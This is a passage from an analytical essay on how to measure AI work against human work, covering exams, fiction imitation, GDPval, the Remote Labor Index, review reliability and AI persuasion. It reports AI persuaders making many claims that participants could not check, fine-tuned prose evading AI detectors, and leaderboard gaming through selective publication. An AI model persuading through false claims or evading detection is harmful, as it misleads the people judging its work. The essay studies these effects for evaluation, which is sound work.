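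- **"Top"** does not name the venues, and a reader might count 5 or 50.

A stricter version could require a named journal to accept, through its ordinary review, a paper written entirely by a model given only the name of a field. That would be clearer, but the journal might take longer than the forecast allows, and one that bans AI authors would never knowingly accept the paper, however good it was.

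Cotra also had trouble judging simpler milestones. The two AI models that helped her score the predictions gave different answers on whether an AI could already organise a child's birthday party, because every component seemed to exist but nobody had documented a case. Even for the mathematical milestone she scored as decisively achieved, solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, the evidence is largely self-reported scores.

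Numerical forecasts can also be hard to check. In January, Cotra expected the best time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. An earlier Planned Obsolescence (2026) post reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She already thought her forecast was too low, but the measurement was too imprecise to show whether the model had passed 24 hours.

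### Acceptance, replication and use

Acceptance is evidence that a few researchers found a paper plausible, relevant and clear enough. Reviewers rarely rerun the experiments, so they mostly have to trust that the authors did what the paper describes. This is riskier with AI-written papers because a model can write a convincing account of a badly designed experiment in hours, and perhaps no person has read the code. Kirgis and colleagues add that developers can cheaply submit many such papers and announce only the acceptances.

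The simplest further check is to run the same code on the same data. In Fujimura's system, a second AI model reran the code for every first draft before the agents revised it. It found problems with how the agents had interpreted their results, and the agents then fixed them. But rerunning the code would not have exposed the flaw in Sakana AI's paper, because the same overlapping data would have produced the same numbers. To find it, someone had to inspect how the program built its test. Fujimura cites Luo and colleagues, who found that such problems, including leaks between training and test data, were much easier to detect from code and logs than from the paper alone.

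Replication goes further by testing the claim again under new conditions. Sakana AI's team did a little of this when they questioned one network's score of 100 per cent. The network's accuracy fell significantly on harder versions of the task, so the perfect score mainly reflected how easy the original task was.

Early judgments can also prove too favorable once people try to use the work. Fujimura describes a large study in which human judges rated research ideas from language models as more novel than experts' ideas, though slightly less feasible. When researchers carried out the ideas, the AI's advantage disappeared. A reviewer of a finished paper has more evidence than a judge of an idea, but neither sees what happens when other people build on the work.

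Use by other researchers is the most demanding test, because a method has to work for people with no stake in defending it. This test is slow, and popularity or a well-known laboratory can attract users to mediocre work. Few AI-written papers have been public long enough to judge this way. Sakana AI published its withdrawn workshop paper, so anyone could repeat the experiment without the overlapping data and check whether its negative result holds.

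## Blind comparisons with students, writers and other professionals

In a controlled blind comparison, researchers collect AI and human work on the same tasks, and judges assess both without knowing which is which. Such a comparison can cover far more work than the three papers in Sakana AI's workshop experiment. The researchers generate the AI work themselves, so they know how much of it a machine wrote. They also choose the people it competes with, whereas the strength of the competition for a prize depends on who enters.

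Researchers can also collect enough judgments to calculate a margin of error. If judges prefer the AI's work in 30 of 50 comparisons, its true win rate could plausibly be between 46 and 74 per cent. With 300 wins in 500 comparisons, the range narrows to between 56 and 64 per cent. These ranges assume that each comparison gives independent information. If 500 people all compare the same two stories, the narrower range applies only to that pair, and researchers learn very little about AI fiction in general.

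### Exam answers at the University of Reading

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison using real university exams. In summer 2023, the researchers used 33 fake student accounts to submit 63 scripts by GPT-4 in five psychology modules at the University of Reading. Real students submitted 1,134 scripts in the same modules. Students took all five exams online at home, with access to books and the internet. Three exams required short answers and two required a 1,500-word essay. The markers did not know about the experiment.

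The researchers used one standard prompt for each type of exam and submitted the answers almost unedited. They did not discard any answers, so there was no selection effect.

Markers raised concerns about only four of the 63 AI scripts, so 94 per cent went unnoticed. On average, the AI scripts scored just over half a degree class higher than the students' scripts, or a little more than five marks out of 100. Only 16 per cent of student scripts beat the AI's median mark on the same module. The grade charts leave out the four suspected scripts, but including so few would be unlikely to change the results much.

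Scarfe and colleagues also report an 83.4 per cent chance that the AI would outperform students. For each module, they repeatedly drew a random group of student scripts as large as the AI group and counted how often the AI group had the higher median mark. The figure therefore compares groups, and is not the chance that a single AI script beats a single student's script, though it is easy to misread that way. The result was close to 100 per cent on four modules and 19 per cent on the fifth, and the overall figure is about the average of the five.

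The fifth module was the only one from the final year of the degree, and its AI scripts scored towards the lower end of the class. There were only three of them, and three students chosen at random would have done worse 19 per cent of the time. The low marks might mean that GPT-4 struggled with more advanced work, but they could easily be bad luck. The researchers were also wary of reading much into them.

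Some of the students had probably used AI too, since nobody supervised the exams and ChatGPT was already popular. The study therefore compares unedited GPT-4 answers with whatever students submitted, not with the work of unaided students. Students' use of AI could have skewed the comparison in either direction, because a student might improve an AI answer or make it worse.

The study shows that a 2023 model could write better exam answers than most psychology undergraduates, at least in the first two years of the degree. These exams largely test whether students understand other people's work. A model trained on a great deal of psychology has an advantage in such exams that it might not have in an essay that needs a new idea.

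### Imitating established authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used a stronger comparison group: 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, which train professional creative writers. The writers and several AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux. The writers had no time limit and received $75 per passage.

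The researchers tested two ways of getting a model to imitate an author. One was prompting, which leaves the model unchanged. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the human writers: 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style and details of the new passage's content.

The other was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular kind of text. It had four steps:

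1. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and divided them into short passages.
2. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage.
3. The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn these descriptions back into the author's own words. They left out the original passages that the human writers had to imitate.
4. Each fine-tuned model then wrote one new passage from a description.

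Readers then saw pairs of passages, one by a person and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. For some pairs they chose the better-written passage. For others they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which can make the preferences sound stronger than they were. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the AI's odds are p / (1 − p) and the human's odds are (1 − p) / p. Dividing one by the other gives

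odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))².

The trained writers' odds ratio for the style of the fine-tuned models was 8.16. This ratio is the square of the odds that they chose the AI, so they chose it about 2.86 times as often as the human, rather than eight times, or in 74 per cent of comparisons. The table shows the share of comparisons that the AI won, with the odds ratio in brackets. The shares for prompted models come from the same calculation, applied to the published odds ratios.

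| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General public | Closer to the author's style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
| General public | Better written | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

Trained writers clearly preferred human work to the prompted models' work, but fine-tuning reversed that preference, by a large margin for style and a much smaller one for quality. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 58 per cent figure runs from about 52 to 63 per cent, so the writers' preference for the AI's prose could be very slight.

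The public already thought that the prompted models wrote better, but agreement beyond chance (kappa) on this question was only 0.08 among the public, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers. A large group can have a clear average preference even when its members often disagree about a particular pair.

The passages were too short to test whether a model can sustain a plot, and the researchers supplied the content. The human competitors were also writing in someone else's voice, which may not be what they do best. The models imitated Nobel laureates, but no reader judged whether an AI passage was better written than the laureate's own. The result is strong evidence about short imitations by a model trained on one author, but weaker evidence about original fiction.

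Fine-tuning also made the AI's prose much harder to detect. Pangram, the detector used in the accusations against prize-winning writers, identified 97 per cent of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. An author who submitted fine-tuned prose to a prize would probably pass such a check.

### Newer comparisons of fiction

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal. Expert readers strongly preferred human writing to that of prompted models, but they preferred the AI writing when the models had been fine-tuned. The study uses the same design as Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, so it is not independent confirmation. After learning that they had preferred AI prose, many writers began to see the value of writing in the process and the writer's intention instead of in the quality of the text. That may be a reasonable view of why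 people write, but it doesn't change the result of the blind comparison.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz that hid who had written each passage. Over 86,000 people took part, and 54 per cent chose the AI's writing. If each reader voted once, the margin of error from the number of readers alone would be only about a third of a percentage point. But a newspaper quiz can include only a few passages, and different ones could easily have given the opposite result. Its readers also choose whether to take part.

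### OpenAI's GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to compare AI with professionals on the kind of work they do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or report.

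For the published results, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled human and AI deliverables on 220 of these tasks. Comparisons took more than an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times per task, and three people graded each attempt.

The blinding was imperfect, because a grader familiar with chatbots could sometimes have guessed which deliverable was the AI's. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

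Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, as better than or equal to the professional's in 47.6 per cent of cases. This is further from parity than it appears, because counting ties as successes raises the score that parity requires above 50 per cent. If two equally good workers tie in a tenth of comparisons, each wins 45 per cent outright and scores 55 per cent on this measure. The margin of error is between about 2 and 7 percentage points, depending on how much independent information the nine comparisons on each task provide.

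OpenAI designed the tasks, ran the models and decided what to publish. A rival company's model came first, which is some reassurance that OpenAI did not arrange the test to favour its own. But a developer that trains models with GDPval in mind could improve their scores more than their usefulness.

Patwardhan and colleagues report that the models' win rates were highest on tasks that take people under two hours and fell as tasks became longer. GPT-5 also did worse when the researchers shortened the requests and left out details, such as where to find the relevant data. In ordinary jobs, people often have to work out such details for themselves.

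Some of the models' failures were easy to fix. General instructions to check formatting and remove unnecessary text, and some improvements to the surrounding software, raised GPT-5's win rate by about 5 percentage points without any change to the underlying model.

### How much time a win rate saves

A win rate can also exaggerate how much work a model saves, because someone has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who asks a model to do a task, reviews the deliverable and does the task again from scratch if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

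model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time.

A task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and a review took 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39 per cent, so the total is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = about 360 minutes.

GPT-5 is about 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it this way makes the professional only 12 per cent faster. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5 per cent, the same calculation gives more than 460 minutes, so using that model would waste time. The calculation understates the benefit of using a model in one respect, because a professional can often repair a poor deliverable instead of starting again, but it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the review misses.

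### Newer results on professional tasks

Other organisations have since used GDPval's tasks to compare newer models with each other. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, runs its own version and reports scores on the Elo scale. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it would win about 44 per cent of comparisons between them. A newer model can therefore be worse at this kind of work. Astra may have scored lower because it did less work on each task, taking 24 turns compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, an Elo difference between two models doesn't show how either compares with a professional.

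For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from outside the AI companies, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 tasks. They found that AI mostly improved gradually on many kinds of task, rather than suddenly on a few. This fits the earlier point that a pass-or-fail measure can make steady improvement look like a jump. They included only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, so their finding may not extend to work that needs drawings, recordings or conversations with clients.

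### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures success on whole freelance projects, and its results are far less favourable to AI. The 240 projects came mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and include architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. The freelancers supplied the original brief, the input files and the work they had delivered, and reported how long it took and what it cost. Half of the projects took at least 11.5 hours, and the average cost was $633.

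Three evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The AI succeeds if its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI succeeds. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

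In October 2025 the best system, an AI agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Almost half of the AI deliverables were of poor quality and more than a third were incomplete. One system delivered an eight-second video instead of the required eight minutes. Others produced childlike drawings, or a house that looked different from one view to the next.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but almost every deliverable failed, so high agreement would be likely even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5 per cent of deliverables without opening them would agree about 95 per cent of the time. The low scores are still credible, since many of the failures were obvious, but the agreement figure doesn't show that evaluators can agree on close cases.

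The results have improved quickly. On Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Anthropic's Fable 5 had an automation rate of 15.8 per cent in July 2026, followed by Opus 4.8 with 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 with 6.3 per cent. Fable 5's figure matches 38 successes in 240 projects, which implies a true rate of roughly 12 to 21 per cent. Manus's six successes imply a rate of roughly 1 to 5 per cent, so the improvement is too large to be luck.

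An earlier figure of 16.1 per cent for Fable 5 also circulates. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could judge only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model.

Part of the improvement comes from a better setup. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, newer models can use over 30 professional applications and work on a project for up to 24 hours. A second AI agent criticises each draft, and the first revises it until the critic accepts it or the budget is spent. That budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, compared with $30 when the index began. These changes are reasonable if the aim is to measure what AI can do now, but they make it hard to say how much of the gain is due to the models.

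The new work also shows why evaluators have to examine files closely. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it supplied was malformed and had no surface textures. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did.

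### Why the two tests give such different results

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 per cent on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compared the same model's work with a professional's, so a difference between models can't explain the gap.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Well-specified tasks in 44 occupations | Freelance projects in 23 categories, including 3D design, video and audio |
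| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Do judges know which work is the AI's? | Not officially | Yes |
| Average time spent on each judgment | Over an hour | 11.4 minutes |
| What counts as success | The judge prefers the AI's work, or calls a tie | The AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the person's, and a client would accept it |

GPT-5 would probably have done better on GDPval if its work had only needed to be acceptable, so the difference in results probably isn't because a client's acceptance is harder to earn than a judge's preference. When GPT-5 lost to a professional, other experts rated its work bad or catastrophic only about 29 per cent of the time, and most often called it acceptable but worse than the professional's. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61 per cent of comparisons, this suggests that no more than about 18 per cent of all its deliverables were unusable.

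The length of the projects doesn't explain much either, because models do about as well on long Remote Labor Index projects as on short ones. They still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) puts the median GDPval task at only 2.34 hours, which would make the difference in length between the two benchmarks even larger than the table suggests.

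The type of work is therefore the most likely explanation. Many GDPval tasks require a document, which a model can write and then read back, while many freelance projects require an animation or a 3D object, which the models of 2025 were poor at inspecting for mistakes. This resembles Greenblatt's view that models do much worse when they can't check their own work.

The judging could also contribute, because evaluators on the Remote Labor Index know which deliverable came from an AI and imagine what a client would accept instead of asking the client. Selection also favors the human work, because freelancers chose which past projects to sell to the researchers, who kept fewer than half of those they received. A second freelancer given the same briefs would probably not succeed on all of them.

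Neither test covers a whole job, and both exclude work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that high scores don't imply that AI can automate entire professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

### What a 50 per cent win rate means

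An AI with a win rate of 50 per cent has, on average, caught up with the people in the comparison, but it may not match the best of them.

Suppose a design firm employs nine typical designers and one outstanding designer. Judges prefer an AI's work to a typical designer's in 54.4 per cent of comparisons, but to the outstanding designer's in only 10 per cent. If the researchers use all ten designers equally often, the AI's overall win rate is

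0.9 × 54.4% + 0.1 × 10% = 50%.

A client who could hire the outstanding designer would get better work from them than from the AI nine times out of ten. The overall figure barely reflects this because only a tenth of the comparisons involve that designer, so someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the AI was as good as the firm.

The average can also hide differences between tasks. An AI that wins half of its comparisons overall might win half on every type of task, in which case someone would have to check all of its work. Or it might win every comparison on half of the types and none on the rest, and a firm could then give it the types it wins and keep people for the others. GDPval's results vary by occupation, with some close to parity and others far below it, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

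GDPval's professionals were probably better than average, since OpenAI required at least four years' experience and a strong record. But each task has only one human deliverable, and OpenAI did not look for the best person in each field. The Remote Labor Index's freelancers had, on average, worked 2,341 hours and earned about $23,000 on Upwork. Their earnings suggest that most were not at the top of their professions. Even so, in July 2026 the best AI failed to match them on five out of every six projects.

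Winning a prize requires much more than a 50 per cent win rate. If an AI's stories are as good on average as those of 99 human entrants, and just as variable, it will win half its pairwise comparisons but come first in only one contest in 100. If its stories are more consistent than people's, it will come first even less often, because the winner is usually someone who has written exceptionally well. AI could therefore equal typical professional writers in blind comparisons for years before it regularly wins literary prizes.

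## How much a human verdict proves

Luck also affects who wins a prize, because two panels that read the same entries often choose differently. Some of the best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference whose organisers have twice given the same papers to two committees.

### Two committees with the same papers

In 2014 the organisers picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers into two committees, which assessed these papers independently. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26 per cent. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists.

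*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 repeat of the 2014 experiment, with 882 papers. The reviewers did not know that a second committee had the same paper. The committees disagreed on 23 per cent of the papers, while committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35 per cent. As in 2014, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

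Many of these papers were borderline. When the organisers asked senior reviewers about the split decisions, they answered 48 per cent of the time that the paper could have gone either way, 45 per cent that their own committee was right, and only 7 per cent that the other committee was right.

The committees agreed much less on which papers to choose for special presentations. One chose 29 and the other 25, with only three in common. Those choices depended partly on which papers would interest a broad audience, but a literary jury has to weigh similar things and may have to choose one story from thousands.

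Reviewers may be better at recognising weak work than at ranking strong work. Cortes and Lawrence looked up the 2014 papers seven years later and found that the review scores of accepted papers did not predict how often other researchers cited them. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and the accepted papers' scores covered a narrower range, which would hide some of the relationship. Still, the result suggests that judges deserve more trust when they call AI work competent than when they call it the best in a strong field.

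### How much a larger panel helps

A simple model shows what is gained by adding judges. Suppose that each score is the work's real quality plus an error, which includes the judge's personal taste, and that different judges' errors are independent. The reliability of a panel's average score is the share of its variation that comes from real quality:

reliability = Q / (Q + E / k).

Here Q is the variance of quality across the entries, E is the variance of one judge's errors, and k is the number of judges. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely numbers spread around their average.

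If a judge's errors are as large as the real differences in quality (Q = E), the reliability is 0.5 for one judge and 0.83 for the average of five. This assumption is realistic for peer review, since Cortes and Lawrence estimated a variance of 1.28 for the part of a paper's score that its reviewers shared and 1.27 for the part specific to each reviewer.

The table shows what these reliabilities mean if quality and errors both follow a bell curve. The last column gives the winner's average real quality in a field of 100, in standard deviations above the field's average. With a perfect panel, that figure would be 2.5.

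| Judges | Reliability | Chance of scoring the better of two entries higher | Real quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 75% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 83% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 87% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 90% | 2.4 |

Five judges will therefore usually choose something very good, though often not the best entry.

Real panels may do worse than this. NeurIPS gave each paper to at least three reviewers, so the model predicts a correlation of about 0.75 between the two committees' average scores. The actual correlation in 2014 was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compare it with 0.50, but that is the model's prediction for two single reviewers. One possible reason for the shortfall is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers, so their errors were not independent. A larger panel should help more when judges score entries before they talk to each other.

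Judges can also agree for bad reasons. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees accepting papers based on how many references they had would agree with each other and still be wrong.

The same model gives rough reliability estimates for literary judgments. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparison, kappa was 0.41 among trained writers and 0.08 among the public, which implies a reliability of about 0.6 for one writer and 0.13 for one member of the public. Averaging the judgments of ten or eleven members of the public would match one writer's reliability, but the average would measure the public's taste, which may differ from the writers'. For essays, Corsi and colleagues cite correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between human markers, which imply a reliability anywhere from slightly below that of the NeurIPS reviewers to excellent.

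Even dozens of votes leave some uncertainty about an entry's place. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten used the decimal places of one review's average score to work out that about 38 readers had probably rated it. One more rating of 1 would have moved the review down four places, though one more 10 would not have changed its place.

### How luck can produce a winner

Repeated attempts let an entrant benefit from the judges' errors. Suppose a model writes ten equally good stories, so that their scores differ only because of those errors. The highest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above their average, or about 2.5 if the model writes 100 stories.

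If the stories are of average quality for the contest, the best-scoring of the 100 will typically beat about 96 per cent of the other entries when one judge scores them, and about 85 per cent when five do. New judges would on average give that story an ordinary score, so rejudging a winner is an easy way to find out how much of its success was luck.

This kind of selection requires access to the scores or permission to enter many times. Someone who can submit only one story has to rely on their own taste.

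Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best version's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports simulations in which testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons. The researchers also entered their own private versions and found that a developer could gain this way even if the versions were identical.

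Entering many works also helps by giving AI more chances to win. If AI entries are as good and as variable as the others, AI's chance of winning equals its share of the field, so 30 AI stories among 100 would produce an AI winner 30 per cent of the time. Unreliable judging moves AI's chance of winning towards this share even when its entries are worse. If the judges drew lots, AI would win 30 per cent of the time regardless of quality.

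A first AI win in any one contest is therefore weak evidence of progress. If AI entries made up 5 per cent of the field in each of 50 contests and were no better than the rest, the chance of at least one AI win would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent, and journalists would report that contest rather than the others. Repeated wins in contests chosen in advance would be much more convincing. If AI entries made up a tenth of each field, they would win three or more of five such contests by luck less than 1 per cent of the time.

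### Length, formatting and fluency

A larger panel reduces independent errors, but it does not remove a preference that all the judges share. Public chatbot votes provide much evidence about such preferences. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Chatbot Arena. Longer answers tended to win, as did those with more bold text and those with more varied vocabulary.

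The researchers then controlled for which model wrote each answer and for the other features they had measured. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11 per cent better odds of winning, and one with a similar advantage in vocabulary had 17 per cent better odds. Between otherwise equal answers, this would raise the chance of winning from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent for bold text and 54 per cent for vocabulary.

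These effects on a single vote are small, but they can change a ranking considerably. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Adjusting for formatting alone moved one model by the French company Mistral from third place to 24th. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that Chatbot Arena's ranking also changed when it was adjusted for length and formatting.

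The voters were not necessarily wrong, since a longer answer may be more complete and bold text can help a reader find the important part. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and could not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability better. They recommend publishing both.

Fiction rarely contains bold text, but polished writing may have a similar effect on readers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers rated AI poems above human ones for rhythm and beauty, but guessed the poems' origin correctly only 46.6 per cent of the time. Perhaps the AI poems sounded more like what most people expect from a poem, and a jury of poets might have marked them down for that.

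### Whether judges know that a text is by AI

Beliefs about who wrote a text can also change a verdict. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in 30 of the same styles. Then 556 people chose which version better matched each style, GPT-4's or an English translation of Queneau's.

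People who saw no labels chose the AI's version 55.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 47.8 per cent with correct labels and 61.5 per cent with the labels swapped. Correct labels turned a slight preference for the AI's work into a roughly even split. Some of the effect may come from Queneau's reputation, because the label named him. Haverals and Martin tried neutral labels only on AI judges, which favoured work labelled as human even more strongly than people did.

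Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found that authorship labels had no clear effect on ratings. They analysed ratings from 254 people who each read a story of about 200 words by Claude, which was labelled as written by a person, labelled as written by an AI, or left unlabelled. Average ratings out of seven were 4.7, 4.5 and 4.4, respectively. However, readers typically guessed that the "human" stories had taken about two and a half hours to write, compared with six minutes for the "AI" stories, and people who imagined more effort tended to enjoy the story more.

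These results are compatible because Todasco and Cesare's study was too small to detect a small effect. Their readers also saw only one story each, and a label may matter more when a judge has to choose between two works of similar quality, as a prize jury does with its finalists.

### Who can recognise machine prose

Hiding the author's identity protects an AI entry from this bias only if the judges can't recognise machine prose. Most people are bad at recognising it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also summarises experiments in which people correctly identified AI-written descriptions of a person 50 to 52 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. In other work, training raised accuracy only to about 55 per cent. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, reached a similar conclusion with 1,054 news readers, but about 98 per cent of the items were machine-written, so their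 comparison with human articles is weak.

People who often use AI for writing can be much better at detecting AI text than people who don't. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked nine people to classify 60 non-fiction articles as human-written or AI-generated. GPT-4o had written half of them. The four people who did not use AI for writing identified 57 per cent of the AI articles but also wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. The five frequent users identified 93 per cent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged fewer than 5 per cent of the human ones.

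The frequent users classified 300 articles in total, including some that the researchers had rewritten to avoid detection. Their majority vote was wrong only once. But one of them caught only five of 30 articles by o1-pro, a newer model, and none of the 30 that had also been rewritten. Five frequent users are too few to show how well such users do in general, and the models date from 2024.

The people who were guessing were nearly as confident as the frequent users, averaging 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4. A juror's certainty that a person wrote a story is therefore weak evidence unless the juror knows AI prose well.

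Even when a contest hides who wrote each entry, a judge who uses chatbots every day may recognise an AI entry and mark it down. A judge who never uses them may admire a phrase that the first has seen many times. The low mark isn't necessarily prejudice, because frequent users often cited formulaic structure and a lack of originality as clues that a text was AI-written, and these would also be faults in a person's essay.

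### AI's skill at persuasion

Judges can also mistake persuasiveness for good reasoning. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with nearly 19,000 text conversations in which an AI or a person tried to persuade a member of the public. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

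The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a conversation about a neutral subject did. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the humans did.

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Its advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters. Without these limits, it answered almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54.

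The extra words let the AI make about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making false claims.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

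The effects mostly faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### What persuasion does to an essay verdict

A judge's finding an essay convincing is usually some evidence that its reasoning is sound, but the evidence is weaker if the writer is good at making unsound arguments convincing. Suppose half of all essays are sound, and a judge finds 80 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the unsound ones convincing. A convincing essay then has an 80 per cent chance of being sound. If a more skilful persuader raises those rates to 90 and 60 per cent, the chance falls to 60 per cent, even though the judge is convinced more often.

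This matters most when judges reward essays that change their minds, as in Open Philanthropy's contest, and less when they have to check each argument's weakest step.

Essay contests also give AI less opportunity to persuade the way it did in these experiments. A word limit restricts the number of claims, and judges can reread a passage or look up a fact. The participants in the experiments were members of the public, who may be easier to persuade than subject experts. When held to human length and speed, the AI only equalled the coached debaters, although that is an impressive standard. The results are most relevant to a long essay full of factual claims that a judge reads once.

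In fundraising, on the other hand, persuading people is the task itself. The charity can count the money, so nobody has to judge the writing. The donation experiment is therefore direct evidence that AI can do one professional task better than experienced people, at least in text and for very small sums. But canvassers can normally use their voice and face too, and a charity might not want donations that depended on false claims.

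### Do AI wins reflect on AI or on its judges?

Even if a contest's organisers confirmed that a model wrote the winning story without human help, people would disagree about what the win showed. The Commonwealth and Caine prizes have already prompted this argument, although the organisers of both let the awards stand after investigating.

One view is that quality in these fields just means satisfying expert readers. A story has no answer key, and it is hard to say what could make it good other than how good readers respond to it. A writer for ArtsHub, an Australian arts publication, describes but does not accept the related view that only the output matters. Supporters can add that nobody doubted the jury when it chose human winners, so critics who question the judges only after an AI wins are changing the test because they dislike the result.

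The opposing view is that a jury's verdict is evidence of quality but can be wrong. A writer for The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, asks whether AI could become a prize-winning author without first becoming a great writer, because the judges have poor taste. The writer relies on detector results and on accusations that most of the accused authors deny, but the opposing view doesn't depend on that evidence. Two competent juries can choose different winners, so quality can't be whatever one jury chooses. Jurors with many entries to read may also miss a simile that sounds beautiful but means nothing. If they later agree with a critic who points it out, the story already had that fault when they judged it.

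The ArtsHub writer's own objection is that readers want contact with another mind, which a machine-written story cannot give them. This objection would apply no matter how good the text was.

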